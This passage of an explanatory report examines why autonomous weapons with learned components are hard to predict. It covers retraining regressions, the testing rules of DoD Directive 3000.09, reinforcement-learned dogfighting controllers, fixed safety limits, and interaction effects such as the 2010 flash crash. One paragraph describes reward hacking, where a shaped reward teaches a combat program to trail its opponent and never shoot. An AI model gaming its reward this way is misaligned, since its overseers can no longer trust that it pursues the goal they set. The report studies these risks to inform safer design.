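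None of the methods in the table eliminates new mistakes. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites another method, from 2024, that blends the old and new networks' weights. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that keeps the old network running and combines its answers with the new network's case by case.

A munition could use that approach very cautiously and dive only if both networks score the object above 0.9. It would then never attack anything that the old version would not have attacked, so the update could not add wrong strikes, but the munition could miss more targets. If the old network misses 5% of tanks and the new one 4%, the pair misses between 5% and 9%, and the munition never attacks the tanks that only the new network can recognise. If an army retrained because the enemy had changed its camouflage, the update would only reduce mistaken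 attacks.

### Retraining during a war

Munitions in a batch that carry the same weights have the same recognition software, so differences between training runs matter only when somebody uses test results from one version to predict how another will behave. After an update, the munition on the launcher may contain a different version from the one that testers examined, lawyers reviewed and crews trained with.

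Developers have strong reasons to update a network during a war, because enemies change their camouflage, vehicles and decoys, and an unchanged network becomes less suited to its inputs. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine and that Russia keeps revising its V2U drone, and it describes Russian forces as learning from every engagement. It does not report how often the networks are retrained, and a revised drone may have a new airframe or radio but the same network.

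How fast developers retrain matters because testing takes time. Suppose a new version is ready every four weeks, and testing and legal review take six. If crews get each version as soon as it is ready, they will fly versions that nobody has finished testing. If the army waits for the tests to finish, crews will fly a version that is at least six weeks old, against an enemy who may have changed the netting since. Which choice is safer depends on how much the battlefield has changed in those weeks and how many new mistakes the update brings.

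Fast updates also make it harder to know which version a crew has. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, treats retraining as a common form of modification. It calls for reassessment after major changes and for procedures to ensure that only the correct configurations are in use. Without such procedures, a crew could launch two identical-looking munitions from the same crate that run different networks, and base its expectations of both on experience with a third.

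### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. The update's release is unconfirmed, so what follows describes the 2023 text.

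After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change to it must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The testing must also identify new operating states, and the department's director of operational testing can order further tests of each new or revised state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that a system must be tested again when machine learning changes its operating state.

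That reading fits a weapon that learns in the field better than it fits version B. Engineers usually think of operating states as modes such as searching, tracking and diving. Retraining version B keeps the same modes and changes only which frames trigger a switch between them. The broader rule about "any further changes" still covers retraining, but the directive does not specify how much testing is appropriate or instruct testers to compare the two versions case by case. An update that raised accuracy from 95% to 96% could therefore pass without anyone discovering its new mistakes.

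Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new round of approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and so fall outside the earlier approval. It is unclear whether a retrained network meets that test, because the program that runs it may be identical, with only the weights changed. Evidence from D'Amour and colleagues suggests that the same design and test score are poor grounds for assuming the same behaviour. But if every retraining counted as a substantial difference, each monthly update would need six approvals, which would stop the updates.

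Under the directive, officials must verify before fielding that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must confirm that its algorithms can take in new data rapidly. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers.

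The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could therefore not send new weights to fielded munitions on its own initiative, although it is much harder to determine what an update changed than to know that it was made.

The Department of Defense requires a legal review when it intends to buy or modify an autonomous weapon, and it sets no minimum size for a modification. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews also covers weapons that were modified after passing a review. Lawyers rely on test reports to judge what a weapon will do, so a review of version B depends partly on how one set of weights performed in tests. In practice, the lawyers could specify in advance which test results an update must reproduce, such as error rates on school buses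 and ambulances, and reopen the review if the update doesn't reproduce them. This would protect only against changes that the tests can detect.

### Updates to hand-written software

Ordinary software updates also introduce faults, as Wallach warned. Programmers call these faults regressions, a term machine learning researchers borrowed. Even if learned recognition were banned, armies would still have to re-test their weapons after every update.

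When engineers change hand-written software, they can usually narrow down where to look for side effects. If they lower version A's upper length limit from 9 metres to 8.5, the new version can treat an object differently only if it measures between 8.5 and 9 metres. Retraining version B can change every weight, and therefore its output for any frame. This difference is smaller when the hand-written program is large.

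Differences between runs of the same training procedure are more specific to machine learning. Training version B twice may produce models that make different decisions, whereas building version A twice from the same source code produces programs that make the same ones. Fixing the random seed and the order of the arithmetic removes this difference, but only if the training images stay the same. Adding a few hundred pictures of snow changes the batches, which changes how the weights evolve during training.

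Version B's developers can at least look for new mistakes easily, without firing anything. They can run the old and new networks on the same recorded frames and list every frame on which the outputs differ. If the new version attacks 30 tractors that the old one did not, the list will include all 30, provided that someone has recorded them.

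## Knowing the goal but not the moves

Version B's neural network selects targets, but hand-written software steers the aircraft, so engineers can calculate its dive path. Developers can also train the steering, usually by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A crew might then be confident that an aircraft will win a fight but have little idea how it will fly.

### Learning from wins and losses

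Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers, only a way of scoring results, so developers can use it for tasks where nobody knows the best action. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in simulated air combat. At each step, the program receives the state of the fight, such as the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and chooses an action, such as pulling back the stick. The simulator then calculates the new state and gives a reward, which can be negative. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions, to increase the total reward over a whole fight.

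A toy policy might make a single decision, whether to attack head-on or circle round behind the opponent. It keeps a total, z, for each option, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities, at first 10% for the head-on attack and 90% for circling. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose that head-on attacks win 70% of simulated fights and circling wins 50%, so the policy as a whole wins 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50%, or 52%. After a large batch of fights, the training program changes each total by about

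Δzₖ = η × pₖ × (wₖ − w̄)

where pₖ is the option's probability, wₖ its win rate, w̄ the overall win rate and η the size of the step. With η = 10, the head-on total rises by 10 × 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.18, and the circling total falls by the same amount. The probability of a head-on attack goes from 10% to about 14%, and after many such steps it approaches 100%. The developers wrote the simulator and the reward, but nobody wrote an instruction to attack head-on. If the simulator ignores collisions, the 70% is too high, and the policy has learned a tactic that works only in the simulator.

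A real dogfight involves thousands of actions, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, but DeMay and colleagues warn that these tend to encourage behaviour nobody intended. Suppose the program earns 1 point for each second it spends behind its opponent and 50 points for shooting the opponent down, in a fight that lasts up to five minutes. Following the opponent for one minute and then shooting it down earns 110 points, while following it for all five minutes earns 300, so the program learns not to shoot. Developers can therefore know exactly what they rewarded and still be wrong about the goal the program has learned.

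DeMay and colleagues work at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that ran air combat trials for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Their most advanced program began with easier versions of the task and fought earlier copies of itself. Whenever the newest copy won often enough, it joined the pool of opponents and the task became harder. The team also wrote some opponents by hand, including one that could slow sharply when an aircraft closed in from behind, so that the pursuer flew past. An engineer can find that manoeuvre in the code and work out what triggers it, but the self-taught program's manoeuvres are not written in its code, and a second training run may produce different ones.

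### Expecting the stronger player to win

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used chess to show how a result can be predictable when the moves are not. Yudkowsky could not predict the world champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but he could expect Kasparov to win because he knew that was Kasparov's goal and thought him strong enough to achieve it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not be able to predict each turn, but still expects to get there.

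Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference page on the same idea, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by copying them. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they could, so they had to give up predicting its moves, but they could still predict that it would try to win. As a player gets stronger, observers become less sure of its exact moves and more sure that it will win.

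The page also compares Deep Blue with a random player. Suppose a game takes 20 moves, each with five options, only one of them good. An observer who can't tell which option is good gives each a 20% chance. These forecasts fit both players equally well, but Deep Blue finds the good move all 20 times, while the random player finds it about four times. If the observer does favour one option, a surprising move from Deep Blue is usually better than that option, while a surprising move from the random player is usually a blunder.

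Confidence in the result therefore depends on the player's competence. A learned controller may perform very well in the conditions its simulator covered but poorly in conditions the simulator left out, such as icing or heavy jamming. In those omitted conditions, the crew may be unable to predict either the moves or the result.

### What Yampolskiy's proof assumes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

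The proof assumes that predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it. However, an engineer with a copy of a frozen policy can run it on a recorded state to see what action it takes, without knowing how to fly. The assumption is more plausible for people who predict without a copy, but it still fails for physical skills. A pilot may predict that an opponent will turn towards him and fire, and still be unable to match its aim.

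The proof also concerns systems smarter than any person, which a dogfighting program is not. For narrower systems, Yampolskiy relies on the observation that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know their programs' moves in advance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but according to a passage he quotes, a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them because it searches among options that people handle badly.

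Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a certain way. Engineers can still prove facts about a particular program, as they have done for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Yampolskiy also does not deny that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

### Counting sequences and counting wins

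If a fight involves 20 decisions with five options each, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible sequences. If engineers simulated 1,000 fights from slightly different starting positions and every sequence were equally likely, the chance that any two fights matched would be about 1 in 190 million. A trained policy produces some sequences more often than others, so repeats would be more common, but the next real fight could easily follow a sequence that nobody has seen.

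The win rate is much easier to estimate because each fight has only two results. If the policy wins 900 of the 1,000 fights, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under 1 percentage point, so its true win rate in the simulator is probably between 88% and 92%. Rare actions are harder to catch. If the policy fires towards a village in one fight in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't do so in any of the simulated fights. Even if it does, the engineers may count that fight as an ordinary win unless they check where the shots went.

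Some policies also choose at random by design. Randomness helps a program discover new tactics during training, and in use it can stop an enemy from learning the program's habits. Suppose a drone escapes a pursuer only if it turns the way the pursuer doesn't expect. A drone that always turns left will stop escaping once the enemy notices, but one that turns left or right with equal probability escapes half the time, however carefully the enemy has studied it. The drone's own crew can't predict the turn either, even with an exact copy of the policy, unless they also have the random numbers it uses.

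Developers can remove this randomness by making the policy always take its most probable action, but that makes the drone easier for the enemy to predict. A programmer can create this kind of unpredictability without machine learning by writing a random turn in one line of code.

### Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials ended in August 2020 with five simulated gun fights between an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and a program from Heron Systems, a small company. The program won all five, mostly with quick shots as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron had trained it on at least 4 billion examples, and that commentators described its aiming as superhuman. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger used tactics like those F-16 pilots normally practise. He survived the early passes only in the fifth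 fight, by manoeuvring more aggressively, but still lost.

Head-on attacks are dangerous for both aircraft because two jets 800 metres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have two seconds to avoid a collision. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained the simulated programs to follow combat training rules or safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

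Heron's program had used head-on shots to beat Lockheed Martin's program 16 to 4 earlier on the day it fought Banger, so spectators could expect more of them without knowing exactly when they would come. Its 5–0 win over Banger was also weaker evidence than it looked, since a program with a true win rate of only 55% would win five fights in a row about 5% of the time. The programs also had perfect information about the state of the fight, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic.

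Learned controllers have since flown real aircraft. In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, against a human-flown F-16 for two weeks, sometimes within 2,000 feet of it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that developers had added structural limits before these flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agents broke none of the training rules that codify pilots' safety and ethical norms. According to Defense News, the pilots on board never had to take over, and officials declined to say how often the AI won.

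Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the developers also sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, which leaves little time to look for new mistakes.

The 2026 flights were closer to realistic combat. In April, an AI agent flew the X-62A on 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The jet's pilot can take back control with a switch.

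In October, two uncrewed FQ-44A aircraft flew coordinated combat manoeuvres using AI software called Hivemind, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), though it is unclear how much of that software is learned. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November that the Swedish company Saab had flown its own AI agents on a Gripen E fighter. The agents were trained in simulators for combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight by sensor and missile without seeing each other. All these flights were tests, but Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range.

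### Whether only the result matters

A commander who trusts a controller to win still has reason to care how it does so, because who is hurt and what else is damaged often depend on the route, the weapon and the moment of firing. Holland Michel's outcome predictability covers these effects as well as winning.

Suppose developers train the loitering munition's flight controller by rewarding it with 1 point for destroying a tank the seeker has selected. The tank drives along an open road and then slows at a junction in a village. If the munition hits it 90% of the time on the road and 97% of the time at the junction, training favours waiting until the tank is among the houses. The crew's forecast that the munition will probably destroy the tank is right whether it strikes on the road or in the village.

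The developers could subtract c points for each civilian hurt. If a strike at the junction hurts two civilians on average and a strike on the road hurts none, waiting earns 0.97 − 2c points, so training favours the road when c is greater than 0.035. This works only if the developers thought to add the penalty and the simulator includes the villagers.

The most effective means may also cause political trouble, as when the shortest route to a target crosses a neutral country. Opponents also judge intentions from behaviour. If a fighter turns its nose towards a patrol aircraft to gain a firing position, its pilot may take this as the start of an attack and shoot first, even if the fighter's software would never have opened fire. The exchange is even harder to predict if a learned controller flies the patrol aircraft too.

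Yet commanders already accept a lot of this uncertainty from people. An officer who orders a pilot to destroy a bridge usually leaves the approach and the moment of release to the pilot. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes DARPA's plans for a similar division of work, in which a human pilot commands the mission while uncrewed aircraft handle individual tactics. If the officer doesn't need to predict every turn the pilot makes, it may seem unreasonable to demand more predictability from software.

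The difference is that the officer already knows a lot about the pilot. They have similar training and follow the same doctrine, so the officer can rule out many actions without mentioning them. A pilot does not need a numerical penalty to know that bombing the hospital beside the bridge would be wrong, or an instruction to avoid maneuvers that would break the aircraft's wings. The pilot can also raise objections before take-off and explain afterwards why the attack came from the north, which helps the officer predict what the pilot will do next time.

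Pilots are not perfectly predictable either, and their explanations can be mistaken or self-serving. A learned controller has one advantage over a pilot, which is that engineers can run it through tomorrow's mission 1,000 times. The 2023 flights suggest that developers can get a controller to follow written rules. Unwritten rules are harder because developers may not notice one until the controller breaks it.

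### Fixed limits on a learned controller

Developers can make some of a controller's behaviour predictable by placing fixed limits on it. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the US Air Force used the X-62A to test safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. One way to enforce such limits is to put a short hand-written program between the policy and the controls. The program checks every command and replaces any that would break a limit.

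To keep an aircraft inside an area, the program has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at speed v, with maximum sideways acceleration a, needs a distance of v²/a to turn parallel to it. At 200 metres a second and 40 metres per second squared (about four times gravity), that distance is 1 kilometre. At 300 metres a second it is 2.25 kilometres, so a speed limit makes the area limit easier to enforce. Engineers can check this calculation without understanding the policy, and it still holds after they retrain the policy.

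Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

Limits do little to help the crew predict individual actions. If the limits remove two of the five options at each of 20 decisions, about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) sequences remain. The crew still cannot predict which one the aircraft will follow, but if the limits work, none of these sequences takes the aircraft outside the area.

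Limits do not prevent harm that can happen within them. In the earlier example, the village junction is inside the search area, so limits on area and speed would not stop the munition from waiting for the tank there. A ban on attacks within 500 metres of the village would, if the village is on the map. A ban on attacks near civilians would require software that recognises civilians, which brings back the problems of learned recognition.

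Even a simple area limit depends on accurate measurements. An enemy could transmit false satellite navigation signals that make the aircraft miscalculate its position and cross the boundary. An enemy who knows where the boundary is could also stay just outside it.

Limits can also affect the win rate. If developers add them after training, the controller may perform badly when the program overrides its commands, because that never happened in training. Training with the limits in place avoids this problem but may produce different tactics. For example, a rule that kept aircraft at least 500 metres apart might have prevented some of the winning shots Heron's program took, so engineers would have to measure the win rate again with the rule in force.

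## Unplanned effects when systems interact

Limits that work when one aircraft flies alone can conflict when there are two. Suppose each loitering munition has one limit that keeps it inside the search area and another that keeps it at least 200 metres from other aircraft. A munition that testers fly alone never has to avoid another aircraft, so it obeys both. If two munitions meet near the boundary, one may be unable to obey both limits, and what it does depends on which check the programmer put last. If the distance check comes last, the munition leaves the area and may start searching a village that nobody approved for searching.

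This is an interaction effect because testing either munition alone would not reveal it. When version A destroys a delivery van, the fault lies in one system, since version A would do the same with no other system nearby. The distinction depends on what separate tests could have shown, not on where engineers make the repair. Engineers could keep the munitions inside the area by reordering the checks, and after an accident they would probably call the old order a bug, even though every munition had passed its tests.

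Such effects are often called emergent behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines this as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. Taken literally, that excludes the two munitions, because an engineer who anticipated their encounter could work out the result from the code. Daniel Trusilo quotes a looser definition in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, behaviour that "cannot easily be predicted" from the parts. This fits weapons better, since the usual problem is that nobody examined the combination.

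### Swarms, allied systems and enemies

How easily engineers can find interaction effects in advance depends on who built the systems. The drones in a swarm usually come from one developer, who has all the code and can fly them together, but the number of possible situations still makes the effects hard to find. If each of ten drones can be searching, tracking, diving, returning or lost, the swarm has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of states, without counting differences in the drones' positions.

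When friendly systems come from different developers, no one has all the code, but the developers can still agree to joint tests. Ten types of system make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test, and an update to any one type can make earlier test results unreliable. Systems can also affect each other without being deliberately linked. Scharre reports that the false missile track behind the Patriot's second shootdown in 2003 was probably due to electromagnetic interference, possibly from radars in an unusual arrangement.

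*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents working across organisations, recommends testing the whole system instead of its components. This means assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and running them for many rounds, because some failures take time to build up. Armies can test a swarm this way and, with more effort, allied systems.

Militaries cannot test how their systems will interact with an enemy's, because each side keeps its code secret, with good reason. Scharre warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an opponent exploits a system's predictable behavior. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) makes the related point that commanders would not want their own weapons to be too predictable. A captured drone may reveal a lot about the enemy's other drones,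 but only until the enemy updates them. Opposing systems may therefore first interact in combat, or in a crisis that has not yet become a war.

Even in a well-tested swarm, individual drones can be hard to predict. Trusilo argues that single drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. Suppose ten drones search ten zones, and each has a 10% chance of being lost before it starts. If every drone has a fixed zone, the swarm has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of searching all ten. If the survivors can take over empty zones and each has time to search two, the swarm needs only five survivors, and the chance rises above 99.9%. But which drone flies over a particular zone, and when, then depends on which others are missing.

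Trusilo argues this without measurements and concludes that critics and supporters of swarms are both right, depending on the level they assess. That gives supporters too much credit when the drones are armed, because the farmer's safety depends on what one drone does over one field. A reliable search of all ten zones may make a wrong strike there more likely.

### Two mild rules that escalate

Simple systems that do not learn can also produce interaction effects. Suppose automatic guns on opposite sides of a border each fire in response to the other's last burst. Side A's gun fires 1.2 rounds for every round it has just received, and side B's fires 0.9. If B's gun fires 100 rounds by mistake, A's fires 120 back, B's then fires 108, A's about 130 and B's about 117.

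Each full exchange multiplies B's fire by ab, or 1.08, so after n exchanges B fires 100 × 1.08ⁿ rounds. That is about 200 rounds after nine exchanges and 1,000 after thirty, even though B always fires fewer rounds than it received. If each exchange takes two seconds, the tenfold increase takes a minute.

The firing grows whenever ab is above 1. If b were 0.8 instead of 0.9, ab would be 0.96 and the firing would halve in about 17 exchanges. A's engineers know a, but they also need to know b to tell whether an accidental burst will grow or die out. Testing B's gun alone would suggest that it reduces the firing.

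The formula gives a condition for growth but doesn't forecast a battle, because real guns run out of ammunition or get hit. It also shows how one side can limit the exchange without the other's agreement. If A's gun never fires more than 150 rounds at a time, B's never fires back more than 135, and the exchange levels off. A could end the exchange by making its gun stop after five rounds of fire and return fire until a person restarts it. But an enemy who knows about either measure can plan a real attack around it.

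Two online booksellers created the same kind of loop by accident. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to be slightly cheaper. The other program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Together, these changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268 each day, doubling them about every three days. At that rate, a $135 book would take about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23.7 million.

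Either program would have looked sensible in a test against a fixed price. Each cycle took a day, which left plenty of time to intervene, but the price passed a million dollars before anyone corrected it.

### The flash crash of 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a similar loop ran in the US stock market within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. Staff of the two federal market regulators published their findings on the crash that September.

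The inquiry found that one firm's automated sale of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, triggered the crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, puts the sale at 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Scharre notes that the sale took 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours.

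High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts sold. CNN's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reports that the selling program then responded to rising trading volume by selling more. But much of that volume came from the fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds, according to FOW, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

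A simplified calculation shows how such a loop could sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute. If the volume in one minute is V, the program sells 0.09V contracts, which produce a volume of 0.09kV in the next. The volume grows if k is above about 11. This is the same condition as for the guns, with a = 0.09 and b = k. Other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The exchange eventually paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

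The selling program was arguably faulty, because a tester could have noticed that it ignored the price. The fast traders' programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from transaction records that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. The crash was therefore partly an interaction effect between one badly designed program and many others that were operating as usual.

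Scharre notes that researchers and other parts of the US government later disputed the official account. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said this conduct had contributed significantly to the imbalance of orders. Investigators had a complete record of every trade and still disagreed about the cause five years after the crash, so a fast accident between autonomous weapons may also be hard to explain.

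Stock exchanges now have more automatic pauses in trading, known as circuit breakers. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre stresses that war has no referee who can impose a pause on both sides, so each army must build in its own pauses.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Scharre and UNIDIR both apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of industrial accidents to autonomous weapons, as John Borrie of UNIDIR had done in a 2014 presentation. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal", meaning rare but inevitable, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a problem in one part immediately affects the next, leaving people no time to step in.

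Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling failed because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed its position. A pressure valve then opened as designed but failed to close again. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

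Scharre concludes that an operator supervising a fast, complex weapon may not understand a failure in time to stop it. UNIDIR adds that backup systems can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because each one creates new interactions and may encourage people to take more risks. Safety measures can also conflict with other aims. For example, a commander who keeps radio silence before a surprise attack cannot monitor the weapon or switch it off.

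UNIDIR discusses Perrow's theory alongside high reliability theory, the view that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Supporters of this view point to aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants, which have fewer accidents than one would expect. Their staff train constantly and are always concerned that a small failure could grow into a disaster. UNIDIR doubts that such a culture among operators would be enough to make weapons safe when they work largely out of the operators' sight.

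Accidents that are "inevitable" over a long enough period can also differ greatly in how often they happen. An accident with a 1% chance of happening each year becomes more likely than not after 69 years, and one with a 0.01% chance after about 6,900 years. No army would treat these two risks alike, but Perrow's theory doesn't supply the rate, and Scharre admits that designers often cannot predict it.

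Organisations with good safety records estimate and reduce their accident rate by repeating the same operations thousands of times among people who all want them to go well. An army can do something similar with its own swarms and, to some extent, with its allies' systems, so normal accident theory is least convincing there. It is much more convincing for encounters between opposing systems, which are hard to rehearse and in which one side is trying to make the other fail.

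### Policies trained against one opponent

Machine learning adds a further problem when developers train a policy by making it compete against an opponent. The opponent's behavior becomes part of the training data, so the policy may work badly against an opponent that behaves differently.

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated drones against each other: a pursuer carrying a net and an evader it had ten seconds to catch. They then tested each pursuer against each kind of evader in 10,000 simulated chases. The table gives the share of chases that ended in a catch in the larger of two arenas (40 by 40 by 14 metres).

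| Pursuer | Hovering drone | Drone that flees by a fixed formula | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the target | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Uses a guidance rule adapted from missiles | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned pursuer was the best at catching the learned evader but by far the worst at catching a drone that stayed still. It ran out of time in 74% of its chases of the hovering drone and rarely crashed. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had probably never encountered a stationary target in training, because the evader was always trying to escape. In a smaller arena, where evaders had less room to move, it caught 91% of the hovering drones.

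The fixed rules also did much better against some opponents than others, but an engineer can see from the rule itself that a drone flying straight at a motionless target will reach it. Nobody could read the learned pursuer's weakness from its weights, and a test against the hardest opponent did not reveal it. Developers who think to test against a hovering target can find the problem quickly, but they cannot run the same check for an enemy drone whose behaviour they don't know.

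Training two policies together can also hide a loss of skill, because a policy can get better against its current partner while getting worse against an older one. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a pursuer to keep another drone in view and an evader to break away. Joint training raised the share of time the evader was in view from 16% to 91% in one run and 79% in another. But when the researchers tested successive versions of the pursuer against an evader saved after 10,000 training updates, that share peaked at 73% and 71%, then fell to 54% and 43%.

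Frozen policies can go through the same cycle if developers keep replacing them. An army that retrains its interceptors against the enemy's newest drone may make them worse against older models that the enemy still flies. Meanwhile, the enemy is retraining its drones against the interceptors, so each side's changes help make the other's tests out of date.

A common remedy is to keep old opponents in the training. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pursuers and evaders that train half the time against the latest opponent and half against a pool of earlier ones, with more practice against those that cause trouble. In the version that Tang and colleagues tested, the chance of meeting opponent i from a pool of K is

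pᵢ = 0.9 × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + f_K) + 0.1 / K

where fᵢ is how often the policy has recently failed against that opponent. With two opponents and failure rates of 60% and 20%, the policy meets the harder one 72.5% of the time. The last term ensures that it never stops meeting the easier one.

Training against a pool of opponents was not clearly better. Tang and colleagues found that, given the same amount of training, policies trained only against the latest opponent did best on average against a range of learned opponents, though they compared only two runs per method. A pool also contains only opponents that the developers' own training produced, so it does not include the enemy's drone.

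Strategies, like flying skills, can perform much worse against new opponents than against familiar ones. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites strategies for a competitive game. Strategies from one method won 78% of games against the five opponents used in development and 34% against five new ones. Those from another method had a much smaller drop and won more than 70% of their games against eight of the ten opponents, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the method.

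These percentages don't measure how often a weapon would fail. Gavin and colleagues gave both drones perfect information about each other in an empty arena, and in their one real flight, a physical drone chased a simulated one for 28 seconds. Tang and colleagues flew two real drones ten times without a crash, in a room six metres across with motion-capture cameras to track them. The mechanism applies to weapons better than the percentages do, because an army that trains a policy against simulated enemies will also find that the real enemy differs from them.

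### Networks that share their mistakes

Learned systems can also fail together when they run the same network. Suppose 20 munitions with copies of version B each meet a similar tractor, and each has a 4% chance of attacking it. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one attack and almost no chance that all 20 would attack. If every copy reacts alike, there is a 4% chance that all 20 attack. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.8 in both cases, but when all 20 attack at once, a commander has no chance to recall the others after the first mistake.

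Scharre bases his warning about such simultaneous failures on argument, not on experiments with weapons. It applies to hand-written software too, such as Version A, which would also attack 20 identical vans.

A mistake shared by several systems can defeat a safeguard that depends on them checking each other, though it is not strictly an interaction effect, since a test of one copy could reveal it. Suppose three munitions observe the same tractor and attack only if at least two classify it as a tank. If each has an independent 4% chance of making that error, the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.5%. If all three carry the same network and receive nearly the same image, the chance stays near 4%. Giving each munition a separately trained network would help, but networks trained on the same images may all have learned the same shortcut.

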